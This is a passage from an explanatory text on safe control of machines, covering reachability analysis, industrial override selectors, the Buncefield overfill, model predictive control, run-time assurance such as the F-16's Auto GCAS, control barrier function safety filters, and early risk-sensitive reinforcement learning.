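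Hamilton-Jacobi reachability applies this to safety. The controller is the evader, an imagined opponent who chooses the disturbance is the pursuer, and capture means entering the failure set. In discrete time, the solution comes from the recursion

V_k(x) = min{ g(x), max_u min_d V_{k+1}(f(x, u, d)) }, with V_H(x) = g(x)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the state, and k counts the time steps from 0 to the final step H.
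- g(x) is the safety margin at x, for example the distance to the nearest obstacle. It is negative inside the failure set.
- u is the control input, and max_u selects the best of those available.
- d is the disturbance, and min_d selects the worst within the assumed bounds.
- f(x, u, d) is the dynamics model, which gives the next state.
- V_k(x) is the value of x at step k. It is the smallest margin that will occur between then and step H if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst.

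The order of max and min matters because the controller must commit to u first, and the opponent then chooses d in response. The outer "min" keeps the worst moment, so a later recovery cannot make up for a crash.

The calculation starts at step H, where the value is the current margin, and works backwards. With enough steps, the values usually stop changing. Once they do, the maximal safe set consists of the states whose value is zero or more, and the safest input at each state is the one that achieves the maximum.

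For the car, let g(x) = p, and treat the wall as a line that the car could run past, so that p becomes negative beyond it. There is no disturbance for now, and the best input is always full braking. With steps of one second, the values of two states change as the calculation looks further ahead:

| Seconds ahead | 30 m away at 20 m/s | 50 m away at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 50 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 32.5 |
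| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | −7.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 or more | −10 | 10 |

The final values are −10 and +10. For any positive speed, the final value is p − v²/10, the position where the car stops under full braking. This is the function h that passed Nagumo's test. That test required someone to propose h first, whereas the recursion derives it from the margin and the model. Looking only a short way ahead can miss a crash. In the table, looking two seconds ahead gives the car that starts at 30 m a value of zero, which counts as safe, although the car reaches the wall at 10 m/s at that moment.

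A road that is wet in places adds a disturbance, which can reduce the braking to as little as 4 m/s². In the worst case the braking is 4 m/s² throughout, so the value becomes p − v²/8, and the car at 50 m has a value of zero. The guarantee holds only if the model f and the bounds on d are accurate. If ice reduces the braking to 2 m/s², the car crashes despite the calculation.

In continuous time, the recursion becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation, often called a Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation when there is an opponent. Ian Mitchell, Alexandre Bayen and Claire Tomlin proved in 2005 that the states where its solution is zero or negative are those from which the worst disturbance can force a failure. *A Novel Unified Framework for Solving Reachability, Viability and Invariance Problems* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes the link with invariance. Removing the largest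 controlled invariant set outside the failure set leaves exactly the states that cannot avoid failure, so one calculation gives both sets.

### Why the calculation stops at about six variables

When no formula for the value is known, a program places a grid over the state space, stores a value at each grid point, and updates every value at each time step. The next state rarely lands on a grid point, so the program interpolates between the values at neighbouring points.

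With 100 points per variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 grid points. Each new variable multiplies that number by 100, so four variables need 100 million points and six need 10¹². *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) puts the storage for a single six-variable grid of about this size at several terabytes. It also notes that a robot arm usually has at least two state variables per joint, position and speed. An arm with seven joints would need 10²⁸ grid points. Searching for the best input can add another exponential factor, because the program may have to try every combination of settings at every point.

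Other aspects of the problem add much less computation. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026) analyses a grid algorithm for machines that switch between several modes of operation. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the time horizon and with the square of the number of modes, but exponentially with the number of continuous variables.

Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at six continuous state variables, and *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts it at roughly five or six. Even six can be too many. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) describes an attempt to compute the value function for a small racing vehicle with six state variables. The computation took over 115 hours even on a coarsened grid, and the result filled 2.4 gigabytes, which leaves room for fewer than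 30 points per variable. The controller using this grid crashed before finishing three laps because interpolation between such widely spaced points was too inaccurate. The experiment served as a comparison for a rival method, so the researchers had little reason to get the best out of the grid, but the storage figures alone show how little accuracy six variables allow.

Engineers have usually computed safe sets in advance and looked them up during operation, which is a problem if the road gets wet in the meantime. Below the limit, faster hardware now lets them recalculate the sets during operation. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) presents a program that does this. On one workstation graphics processor, it solves a standard three-variable pursuit problem 112 times a second with 51 points per variable, and a four-variable problem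 61 times a second with 31 points per variable.

The program slows quickly as the grid gets finer. Going from 51 to 101 points per variable makes the three-variable problem about eleven times slower, partly because a finer grid also requires shorter time steps. With four variables and 51 points each, one solution takes 0.22 seconds, nearly seven times Weekly and Bayen's target. They say of the exponential growth that "we only move the constants". They demonstrated the program in a simulation that sends six drones to wildfires, but left the most important safety test for future work, in which a robot relies on the recalculated set to avoid failure while conditions change.

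To go beyond six variables, researchers have to avoid the full grid. If a system splits into two independent parts with three variables each, two grids of a million points each can replace one of 10¹², but most systems do not split this way. Other methods use formulas named after the mathematician Eberhard Hopf to calculate the value at one state at a time, without a grid. For nonlinear systems, Weekly and Bayen describe recent versions that replace the model with a linear one and treat the error as another opponent. The guarantees hold in many dimensions but are conservative, so the method rejects some safe states. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026), Feng, Sahin and colleagues train neural networks to approximate the value function in problems with up to 80 variables, though such approximations are harder to certify than a grid.

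## How did industrial controllers respect limits on pressure, speed and power?

A refinery unit has far more than six state variables, so its engineers could not compute a safe set on a grid. They relied on simpler devices, most of them still in use, to keep pressures and temperatures within limits. From the 1970s, they also included the limits in the controller's calculation.

### Valves that can open no further

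Every actuator, such as a valve, pump or motor, has a maximum setting. When it reaches that setting, it saturates, and any larger output the controller calculates has no further effect. Saturation causes problems for the standard industrial controller, whose output is the sum of a term proportional to the present error and a term, called the integral, proportional to the error accumulated over time. The integral removes the small lasting error that the proportional term would leave on its own.

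Suppose the integral term of a cruise control opens the throttle by one percentage point per second for every m/s that the car is below 20 m/s. On a steep hill, the car manages only 17 m/s at full throttle. After a minute the integral has grown by 180 points, but the throttle cannot open any further. Beyond the crest the car soon exceeds 20 m/s, but the throttle stays fully open until the time spent above that speed has cancelled those 180 points. At 23 m/s this takes another minute. Engineers call this problem integrator wind-up.

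The usual cure feeds the difference between the actual and the calculated input back into the integral I:

dI/dt = K·e + (u_actual − u_calculated)/T

Here e is the error, K is the integral gain and T sets how quickly the correction acts. The extra term is zero while the throttle is within its range. At full throttle it is negative and stops the integral from growing. With T at 10 seconds, the calculated throttle on the hill levels off at 130%, and at 23 m/s it is back within range in about seven seconds. The chemical engineer Sigurd Skogestad recommends this scheme in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements*, and adds that a controller needs the same protection whenever another controller takes over its actuator.

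### Handing the valve to another controller

Such takeovers are a common way to enforce limits. In *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, Skogestad (2026) gives the example of an oil and gas well whose operator sets the opening of a feed valve. If the valve opens too far, the pressure in the well can fall below 170 bar, which may damage the reservoir. A pressure controller calculates the opening that would hold the well at 170 bar, and a simple component called a MIN-selector sends the smaller of the two openings to the valve. While the pressure is well above the limit, the operator's setting is the smaller one. When the pressure falls to the limit, the pressure controller takes over until the pressure recovers.

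Another override protects the tank that separates the gas from the liquid. A compressor normally holds the tank at 70 bar by drawing off gas. If the compressor reaches full speed, the pressure rises, and a second controller, set to 71 bar, starts to close the feed valve. In Skogestad's simulation, the operator raises the feed setting from 47% to 75%. The compressor reaches full speed, the pressure settles at 71 bar, and the valve stops slightly short of 75%.

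Sometimes two limits conflict. In a barn in a very cold winter, running the fan makes the cows colder, but without it carbon dioxide builds up. A limit that calls for more fan speed goes through a MAX-selector, and one that calls for less goes through a MIN-selector. The selector closest to the fan overrides the other, so the designer uses it for the most important limit. Skogestad simulated the barn at −40 °C outside with the heater at full power. The fan kept the carbon dioxide at 3,000 parts per million, the level above which the cows would fall ill, but the barn cooled to −6.4 °C, although the controllers were supposed to keep it above freezing.

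Jet engines use similar logic. Csank, May and colleagues (2010), in *Control Design for a Generic Commercial Aircraft Engine*, describe a simulated engine with limiters for shaft speed, combustor pressure and acceleration. They set the maximum shaft speeds at 110% of the highest speeds that normal flight requires. According to *Reducing Conservatism in Aircraft Engine Response Using Conditionally Active Min-Max Limit Regulators*, this logic makes engines respond to the throttle more slowly than they need to. The paper proposes activating each limiter only when the engine is close to that limit.

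Industry has used selectors for more than sixty years, but Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad write in *Systematic design of active constraint switching using selectors* (2020) that engineers have designed them by intuition and experience. With some settings and noisy measurements, the controllers can switch back and forth rapidly or even behave chaotically. Skogestad counts their stability among the unresolved theoretical questions, so part of safe control's long history is successful use with little proof.

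A selector also reacts only to present measurements. An override that brakes fully when a wall is 10 m away cannot prevent a crash at 20 m/s if the car needs 40 m to stop. The designer has to allow for the car's momentum by setting the limit further from the danger.

### A shutdown system with its own sensor

If a controller and its alarms rely on the same sensor, a fault in that sensor can disable both. Plants that handle dangerous materials therefore have a separate shutdown system, with its own sensor and its own way of stopping the process.

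The Buncefield oil depot, near London, had such a system. *Buncefield*, a report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates major industrial hazards in Britain, explains why it failed. On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began to flow into Tank 912. A gauge displayed the level in the control room and was meant to trigger three alarms. At 03:05 the next morning the gauge stuck, so the alarms could not sound while the tank kept filling. An independent switch, set at a higher level, should then have closed the pipeline valves. But the switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position, and nobody had fitted one. The firm that installed the switch apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering.

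Petrol began to spill from the roof at 05:37. The vapour exploded just after 06:01, by which time more than 250,000 litres had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire lasted five days.

The gauge and the switch were technically separate, but both depended on the same site management, which had put up with the gauge sticking since August. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, records that the investigators afterwards recommended a high-integrity system to prevent overfilling and a common method for assessing how reliable such systems must be.

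### Limits inside the calculation

A refinery unit often earns the most when it runs at several of its limits. The optimal controllers of the 1960s did not account for limits, and *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) gives this as one reason these controllers had little influence on refineries. Engineers at Shell Oil developed an alternative and first used it in 1973. Jacques Richalet and colleagues independently developed another and reported in 1976 that they had used it on a refinery column, a power-plant steam generator and a plastics plant. Both are forms of what engineers now call model predictive control (MPC).

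At every time step, the controller measures the state x₀ and uses a model f to plan N steps ahead:

minimise ℓ(x₀, u₀) + ℓ(x₁, u₁) + … + ℓ(x_{N−1}, u_{N−1})

subject to x_{j+1} = f(x_j, u_j), with every input u_j and every state x_j within its limits

The stage cost ℓ is typically the squared distance from a target plus a penalty on the input. The controller applies only the first input, u₀, then measures the state again and makes a new plan. A 1967 textbook had already described this idea, but Qin and Badgwell credit industry with making it work in operating plants.

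The early versions handled limits in a rather improvised way. In 1983 Shell engineers wrote the whole task as a quadratic program, with a quadratic objective and the limits as linear inequalities. Any local minimum of this program is also a global one, so standard software solves it reliably.

The motive was mainly economic, because steadier control lets a plant run closer to a limit without crossing it. Richalet's group reported a gain of $150,000 a year from the refinery column. Most of the products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed had hard limits for valves but soft limits for temperatures and pressures, meaning the controller could exceed those limits at a penalty. If every limit is hard, a large disturbance can leave the controller with no permissible plan. A plant with soft limits still needs its separate shutdown system.

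Qin and Badgwell counted more than 4,600 applications up to 1999, over twice as many as in their survey five years earlier. Refining accounted for 67% of those they could classify. The figures are rough because vendors supplied them and decided what counted as one application, which could be a controller for an entire chemical plant or an engine controller sold in thousands of copies. The survey also left out systems that operating companies had developed for themselves. In *Model-Predictive Control in Practice*, Badgwell and Qin likewise describe refining and chemicals as the areas where the technology is most widely accepted.

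### A plan that is legal and fatal

A car is 45 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and its predictive controller plans two seconds ahead. The controller's objective penalises only departures from 20 m/s, so the optimal plan is to coast at that speed, which leaves the car 25 m from the wall after one second and 5 m after two. The plan satisfies every limit because it contains no collision within those two seconds. The controller carries out the first second and plans again. The car now has 25 m left and needs 40 m to stop, so every possible plan ends in a crash.

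A longer plan helps, but the necessary length depends on the speed, since the car takes four seconds to stop from 20 m/s and six from 30 m/s. A better remedy is to require that the plan end in a state from which the car can still stop, which means p ≥ v²/10. Coasting ends with 5 m left at 20 m/s, where the car would need 40 m to stop, so the controller rejects it. Full braking ends with 15 m left at 10 m/s, where the car needs only 10 m, so the controller can accept it. It can also accept coasting for up to a quarter of a second before braking fully.

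Control theorists call the set of permitted end states the terminal set. It must be a safe set with a known controller that keeps the system inside it, as full braking does here. It can be much smaller than the largest safe set.

Once the controller has carried out the first step of a plan that ends in the terminal set, it can make a new plan by adding one step of the known controller to the rest of the old one. The new plan also respects all the limits and ends in the terminal set. After one second of full braking, for example, the car is at 27.5 m and 15 m/s. The rest of the old plan takes it to 15 m and 10 m/s, and the added second of braking takes it to 7.5 m and 5 m/s, where it needs only 2.5 m to stop. So if a permissible plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step. This property is called recursive feasibility.

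A similar argument proves stability. The designer adds to the plan's cost a terminal cost F, which depends on the end state. Inside the terminal set, the known controller must satisfy

F(next x) + ℓ(x, u) ≤ F(x)

The extended plan's cost is then at most the old plan's cost minus ℓ(x, u), the cost of the step just taken. If V(x) is the cost of the best plan from state x, then V(next x) ≤ V(x) − ℓ(x, u). V therefore falls until the system reaches its target, so V is a Lyapunov function.

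David Mayne and three co-authors brought these conditions together in general form in 2000. By then, industry had been using MPC for more than 25 years. Qin and Badgwell found that no product made full use of the stability theory, and that industrial users did not regard stability as a serious problem. Vendors tested their controllers in simulation instead, although nobody can simulate every combination of active limits. Industry evidently did not need a general theory to adopt MPC, but many refinery processes are stable without a controller and change slowly, so this record is weak evidence about faster or unstable machines.

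Requiring the predicted state to end in the terminal set also makes the optimisation harder. Limon, Alamo and colleagues (2006), in *On the Stability of Constrained MPC Without Terminal Constraint*, identify a region of starting states from which the controller remains stable without this requirement.

### Plans that survive disturbances

Recursive feasibility depends on the system ending up where the model predicts. Baldivieso Monasterios and Trodden describe how a persistent disturbance can destroy the guarantees of both recursive feasibility and stability. Planning for every possible sequence of disturbances would restore them, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

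Tube MPC avoids this by planning for an imaginary system without disturbances. A simple feedback rule keeps the real state within a band around the planned one, called the tube. The planner tightens all the limits to leave room for the tube and the feedback corrections.

The chemical reaction from the previous section is a convenient example:

new x = 2x + u + w, with x between −4 and 4, u between −3 and 3, and w between −1 and 1

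Let z be the planned temperature deviation and v the planned input, so that new z = 2z + v. The controller applies u = v − 2(x − z), where x is the real deviation. Substituting this gives new x − new z = w, so the real deviation never differs from the planned one by more than 1 degree. The corrections can use up to 2 of the 3 degrees of heating or cooling. The planner must therefore keep z within 3 degrees and v within 1.

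With so little input left, the planned deviation can stay within its limits forever only if it starts within 1 degree. The real deviation can start up to 1 degree further out, so the method works from any deviation within 2 degrees. In this system, that is the largest safe set, but in more complicated systems a tube usually excludes some safe states.

A reference governor is a simpler addition to a controller that already works, because it changes only the controller's target. If a jump to the desired target would break a limit, the governor moves the target only as far as it predicts is safe, then repeats the calculation at the next step. A governor could make the parking controller that aims to stop 5 m from the wall but overshoots by 6 m safe by first setting a target farther from the wall, then moving it closer in small steps. Often the governor has to calculate only one number, the fraction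 of the way to move the target. It cannot help if the original controller is unstable.

### The price of a good model

All these predictions need a model, which most industrial users build from experiments on the plant. Engineers vary the inputs one after another and record the response. Qin and Badgwell expected shorter tests to save users a lot of money. They also found that only one vendor's design method used estimates of the model's error, and users had no way to tell when a model had become too inaccurate.

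The controller must also finish its optimisation before the next step. That was easy in refineries, where it had about a minute. But in most products, the solver's computing time grew with the cube of the number of planned moves. Qin and Badgwell doubted that a controller tracking a missile, with only a few milliseconds per step, could solve the full problem. Some products used faster approximations. More efficient algorithms already existed, whose computing time grew only in proportion to the number of moves.

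Skogestad argues that academics have overrated model predictive control (MPC), because selectors can often keep a plant at its most profitable limits without a detailed model. He still prefers MPC where several inputs and limits interact so strongly that no simple pairing between them works.

A controller that updated its own model would avoid some of the expense of testing. Only two such adaptive MPC products had reached the market by the 2003 survey, despite strong demand. Qin and Badgwell attributed this to "the difficulty of doing adaptive control in the real world".

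## How can a separate safety layer correct a controller that nobody has verified?

A predictive controller optimizes profit and enforces the limits in the same calculation, so engineers have to redo the safety argument whenever they change that calculation. Another approach separates these two jobs, as a plant with a separate shutdown system does. A capable but unverified controller runs the machine, and a simpler, verified layer overrides it when its next action would lead to danger.

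Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this idea into the Simplex architecture in the mid-1990s. They wanted companies to be able to upgrade control software in a running system safely, even if the new version had a fault. Simplex has a primary controller, which does the useful work, and a backup controller, which only keeps the machine safe. A monitor watches the machine's state and the primary controller's proposed input, and a switch hands control to the backup when necessary.

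In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) call all layers of this kind run time assurance. The layer's guarantee does not depend on how the primary controller works, so that controller can be a pilot, a conventional program or a neural network. Engineers can verify the layer once and then change the primary controller without verifying the layer again.

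Hsu and colleagues show that an ideal safety filter, separate from the controller, still allows the best performance that any safe controller could achieve. Such a filter rejects an input only if that input could take the system out of the largest safe set. Engineers can rarely compute that set, so a practical filter uses a smaller one and sometimes intervenes unnecessarily.

### Checking that the backup would still work

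The monitor checks whether the backup controller could still save the machine after the proposed input. For the car approaching a wall, the backup controller brakes fully, at 5 m/s². Suppose the layer runs its check once a second, the car is 65 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and the driver wants to coast. Another second of coasting would leave 45 m, and the car needs 40 m to stop, so the monitor allows it. A second later, coasting again would leave only 25 m, so the monitor rejects it and the layer brakes fully. The car can still stop in time because the previous check allowed coasting only if it would leave at least 40 m.

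This check needs a formula for the safe set. Without one, the monitor can simulate the backup controller from the predicted state. It accepts the proposed input if the simulated machine avoids every failure state and ends in a small set where it can stay safe for ever. This set plays the same role as the terminal set in model predictive control. For a car, it can be all the states in which the car is at rest in front of the wall. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its designers can use a circle in clear airspace, and spacecraft designers can use a safe orbit.

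A simulation follows a single path instead of filling a grid, so it remains practical when a machine has too many state variables to compute an exact safe set. Even the backup controller can be unverified. If it finds no safe path from the predicted state, the monitor rejects the proposed input, and the machine follows the last path that passed the check. The main weakness is that the simulation becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

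### A fighter that pulls itself up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is a layer of this type, and the primary controller it corrects is a human pilot. F-16 fighters began to carry it in the autumn of 2014. It repeatedly predicts the path of one recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at 5 g. If the predicted path comes within a buffer distance of the terrain on a digital map, the system flies the manoeuvre.

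In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots. The aircraft then dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. At 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet, the instructor, who was flying another aircraft, told the student to recover. Around the third call, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took over. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground, though a single rescue doesn't show how often the system works.

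The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions last among its three main requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". Hobbs and colleagues report that this order proved critical to the system's acceptance. To avoid doing harm, for example, the system must stay inactive when a subsystem it relies on has failed, since a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. It also stays inactive during landings and aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt a manoeuvre or turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off, leaving them with no protection.

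The designers therefore needed to know how late the system could act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and began to recover when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that Auto GCAS would not annoy pilots if it acted less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the manoeuvre could clear the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then.

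In 2017 the standards body ASTM International published the first standard for run time assurance on unmanned aircraft. The standard follows the Simplex design, and its 2021 version also allows filters that do not work by switching.

### From barrier certificates to control barrier functions

A switching filter intervenes abruptly. In a car, passengers would feel nothing until the brakes came on at full force. The primary controller may also steer straight back towards the boundary when it regains control, causing rapid switching, called chatter, that wears out the actuators. Some designs reduce chatter by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met. In Auto GCAS, the aircraft must be clear of the terrain. Barrier functions avoid these problems by correcting the input gradually.

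They grew out of a method for proving safety. In 2004 Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced the barrier certificate, a function B of the state with three properties:

- B is zero or negative wherever the system can start.
- B is positive at every failure state.
- B never increases as the system moves.

A system with such a function can never reach a failure state. Like Nagumo's theorem, this proves safety without solving the equations of motion. If those equations are polynomials, a computer can search for B, enforcing the three conditions with polynomials that are sums of squares and so can never be negative. But a barrier certificate applies to a system whose controller is already fixed, so it does not show an engineer which input to choose.

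Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer added the choice of input in 2007, with the first control barrier function. Their condition was, in effect, that at every state some input must achieve ḣ ≥ 0, where h is the function from Nagumo's theorem and ḣ is dh/dt. A filter that enforces ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere is safe but far too strict, because it makes the car brake fully however far away the wall is.

Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada relaxed the rule in 2014 and, together with Xiangru Xu, had refined it by 2017. The modern condition is

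ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The simplest choice is α(h) = h. The margin h may now shrink, but only slowly when little of it is left. At the boundary, where h is zero, the rule is the same as Nagumo's condition. If the margin shrinks as fast as α(h) = h allows, it halves about every 0.7 seconds and never reaches zero.

Ames and colleagues prove that this condition is no stricter than necessary. If some controller can keep the system inside a bounded safe set whose function h has a non-zero gradient on the boundary, then h satisfies the condition for some choice of α. Although safe control has a long history, this part of it is younger than much of the safe RL research that Gu and colleagues review.

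### The smallest change that keeps the car safe

Let u be the car's acceleration, between −5 and 5 m/s², with negative values for braking. Since p falls at the rate v and v changes at the rate u, the margin h = p − v²/10 changes at the rate

ḣ = −v − (v/5)·u

With α(h) = h, the condition ḣ ≥ −h becomes, for a car moving towards the wall,

u ≤ −5 + 5h/v

At 20 m/s this gives the following limits:

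| Distance to the wall (m) | Margin h (m) | Limit on u (m/s²) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 5 | The driver is free |
| 60 | 20 | 0 | The driver may coast but not accelerate |
| 50 | 10 | −2.5 | The car must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more |
| 40 | 0 | −5 | The car must brake fully |

The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at every moment:

minimise (u − u_proposed)²

subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)) and −5 ≤ u ≤ 5

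At 50 m from the wall, the filter raises a driver's braking from 1 m/s² to 2.5 m/s², but it doesn't change braking that is already 4 m/s². In many machines, the rate of change of the state depends linearly on the input u, so the safety condition is a linear inequality in u and the problem is a quadratic program, the type that Shell's engineers used in 1983. A computer can solve it very quickly because it doesn't involve planning future steps.

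The choice of α determines when the filter starts braking and how suddenly the braking builds up. With α(h) = 4h, the driver can coast until the car is 45 m from the wall instead of 60 m, but the braking builds up more suddenly. Steeper functions also need more frequent updates, because the computer holds each input constant between updates. According to a condition from Hsu and colleagues, a filter with α(h) = 4h must update more than four times a second.

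The 2014 paper applied the method to adaptive cruise control. The margin is the distance to the car ahead minus the distance the following car covers in a fixed time. The quadratic program treats this margin as a hard constraint and the driver's chosen speed as a soft one, with a penalty for missing it. Ames and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a small wheeled robot followed another while staying in its lane.

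The Robotarium, a laboratory whose small robots anyone can program over the internet, uses barrier filters to run code from strangers. Checking all submitted code in advance would take the operators far too long, so a quadratic program adjusts the robots' commands just enough to prevent collisions. The operators could work out the safe sets in advance because the robots follow a very simple model of motion.

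### Filters that plan ahead, and what each filter must know

A predictive safety filter keeps the model, the limits and the terminal set of model predictive control but has a different objective. Among the plans that satisfy those constraints, it looks for the one whose first input is closest to the proposed one:

minimise (u₀ − u_proposed)²

If some valid plan begins with the proposed input, the filter passes that input on unchanged. Otherwise it applies the first input of the plan it found. If it finds no plan, the machine follows the rest of the previous plan. Kim Wabersich and colleagues first proposed such filters in the tube form, which keeps the guarantee under disturbances.

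Suppose the car is 45 m from the wall, moving at 20 m/s, and the driver wants to coast. The table below compares the filters in this state. The switching and predictive filters use one-second steps, the predictive filter plans two steps ahead, and the barrier filter uses α(h) = h.

| Filter | What the designer must supply | Work during operation | Braking applied (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | A backup controller, with either a known safe set or a model for simulating the backup | One check or one simulation per step | 5 |
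| Barrier | A valid function h and a model that gives its rate of change | A small quadratic program | 3.75 |
| Predictive | A model and a terminal set with a known controller | Optimisation of a whole plan | About 3.6 |

The braking figures depend on these settings, but the difference in what the designer must supply is general. A barrier filter needs little computation during operation because the designer has already done the hard part, finding h. It needs no separate backup controller, although Hsu and colleagues point out that the input that raises h fastest implicitly serves as one. A predictive filter can start from a small terminal set because planning extends the region in which it can operate, but it must solve a larger optimisation problem within each step.

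### Where safety filters fall short

Any safety layer adds cost, parts that can fail and possible targets for an attacker. Hobbs and colleagues advise against one if a simple controller can meet the requirements or if engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively.

The biggest difficulty with barrier filters is that nobody has a general way to find a valid h. Sum-of-squares methods require polynomial equations and a lot of computation. Some researchers instead learn h from examples of safe behaviour. According to Hsu and colleagues, the existing methods tend to work only for restricted classes of system and scale poorly. The value function from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a valid barrier function if it is smooth, but grid methods can compute it only for systems with few state variables.

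It is tempting to choose something simple for h, such as the distance p. But p changes at the rate −v, which does not contain u, because the brakes affect the distance only through the speed. The quadratic program then has nothing to adjust. Exponential control barrier functions get round this by also restricting the second derivative of h. With both of their rate settings at 1, the rule for the car is

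u ≤ p − 2v

This rule doesn't account for how strong the brakes are. A car that is 20 m from the wall at 20 m/s meets the rule's conditions for a safe start, but it would have to brake at 20 m/s², four times its maximum.

Even a carefully chosen h can fail if the input limits change. On a wet road where the vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s², the filter based on h = p − v²/10 has no solution at 20 m/s once h falls below 4 m. The designer would have to use the wet-road function p − v²/8 from the start.

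A filter also needs information about where the obstacles are. For a robot in an unmapped building, Hsu and colleagues describe a filter that rejects any move after which the robot could not stop within the space it has already seen to be free. This works if nothing else in the building moves. When people are moving around, a filter that guards against the worst each of them could do can leave the robot unable to move in a crowd. A filter that relies on predictions of human behaviour is less restrictive, but its guarantee can fail when somebody does something unlikely.

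Separate safety layers can also conflict, for example when an aircraft is about to hit the ground and enter a no-fly zone at the same time. Hobbs and colleagues describe an experimental design that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so it may steer the aircraft into the no-fly zone to avoid the ground. A combined layer could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

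In other cases the filter keeps the machine safe but stops it from doing its job. Suppose a robot's target lies directly behind a round pillar and its controller always drives straight at the target. The smallest change that keeps the robot safe is to slow it down without turning it, so it stops in front of the pillar. Control theorists call such a state an undesirable equilibrium. The filter guarantees that the robot won't hit the pillar, but not that it will reach the target.

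Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, describe a more serious problem, in which a filter enforces its constraint while another part of the state grows without limit. Their simplest example has three state variables. The constraint is that x₁ must not become negative. The second variable, x₂, is the rate of change of x₁, and the input controls how fast x₂ changes. The third follows the equation

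dx₃/dt = a·x₃ + 3x₁ + x₂

The original controller brings the system to rest at its target whether a is −1 or 1, and x₁ never becomes negative. The filter still intervenes, because x₁ falls faster than the filter's barrier condition allows. That condition also prevents 3x₁ + x₂ from becoming negative. If a is 1, a positive x₃ can then only grow, and in the simulation it grew without limit, so the filter made a working controller fail. If a is −1, x₃ tends to shrink by itself, and the filtered system still reached its target.

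Choi and colleagues conclude that, for linear systems with one input, a barrier filter can be guaranteed to keep the whole state bounded only if the variables outside the constraint settle by themselves. Nonlinear systems can meet a weaker condition, which requires a controller that stabilises those variables without violating the barrier condition. In a simulation of a pole on a cart with drag, an ordinary barrier filter kept the pole within 60 degrees of upright but let the cart drift away. A controller designed to meet the weaker condition stopped the drift when the filter's rate settings were 10, but not when they were 2.

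A second input can also help. When Choi and colleagues added a motor at the pole's hinge and put a stability constraint in the quadratic program, the cart stayed near its starting point even without drag. All of these results assume unlimited inputs, and the paper warns that real limits can make the remaining variables harder to stabilise.

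## How did reinforcement learning come to treat safety as a constraint?

A safety filter corrects a controller from outside, whatever the controller's goal. Most safe RL researchers instead build the safety limit into the problem the learner solves. The mathematics for this came from operations research, the study of decisions about matters like inventory, repairs and queues.

Reinforcement learning (RL) adopted the Markov decision process (MDP) as its basic model. An MDP has a set of states, the actions available in each state, a reward for each action, and the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The usual aim is to maximise the expected total reward, which is an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. A policy can do well on that average and still occasionally end in disaster.

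### Caution about the reward

In 1972 Ronald Howard and James Matheson, in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the expected reward with the certain equivalent. This is the fixed sum that a decision maker would accept in exchange for an uncertain total reward R:

certain equivalent = −(1/θ)·ln E[exp(−θR)]

Here E is the average and θ is the degree of risk aversion. When θ is small, the formula is roughly the average of R minus θ/2 times the variance of R, so a cautious decision maker accepts a somewhat lower average reward to get a smaller spread.

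Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, observed that most RL researchers had so far ignored such alternatives. He proposed a variant of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action in each state, that minimises the worst possible total cost instead of the average. This can be too cautious. For example, a driver who judged every trip by its worst possible outcome would never drive. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2002), Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier wrote that the worst-case criterion is usually too restrictive. They also saw no obvious way to turn the exponential formula into an algorithm that learns without a model.

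These criteria work only if the reward reflects the danger. Suppose driving fast earns 10 and crashes with probability 0.1, while driving slowly earns 6 and never crashes. The reward depends only on speed, and a separate signal records crashes. Driving fast then earns 10 even when the car crashes, so its reward has no spread and its worst case is better than driving slowly. An agent using even the most cautious of these criteria would therefore drive fast.

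### Constraints from stockrooms and networks

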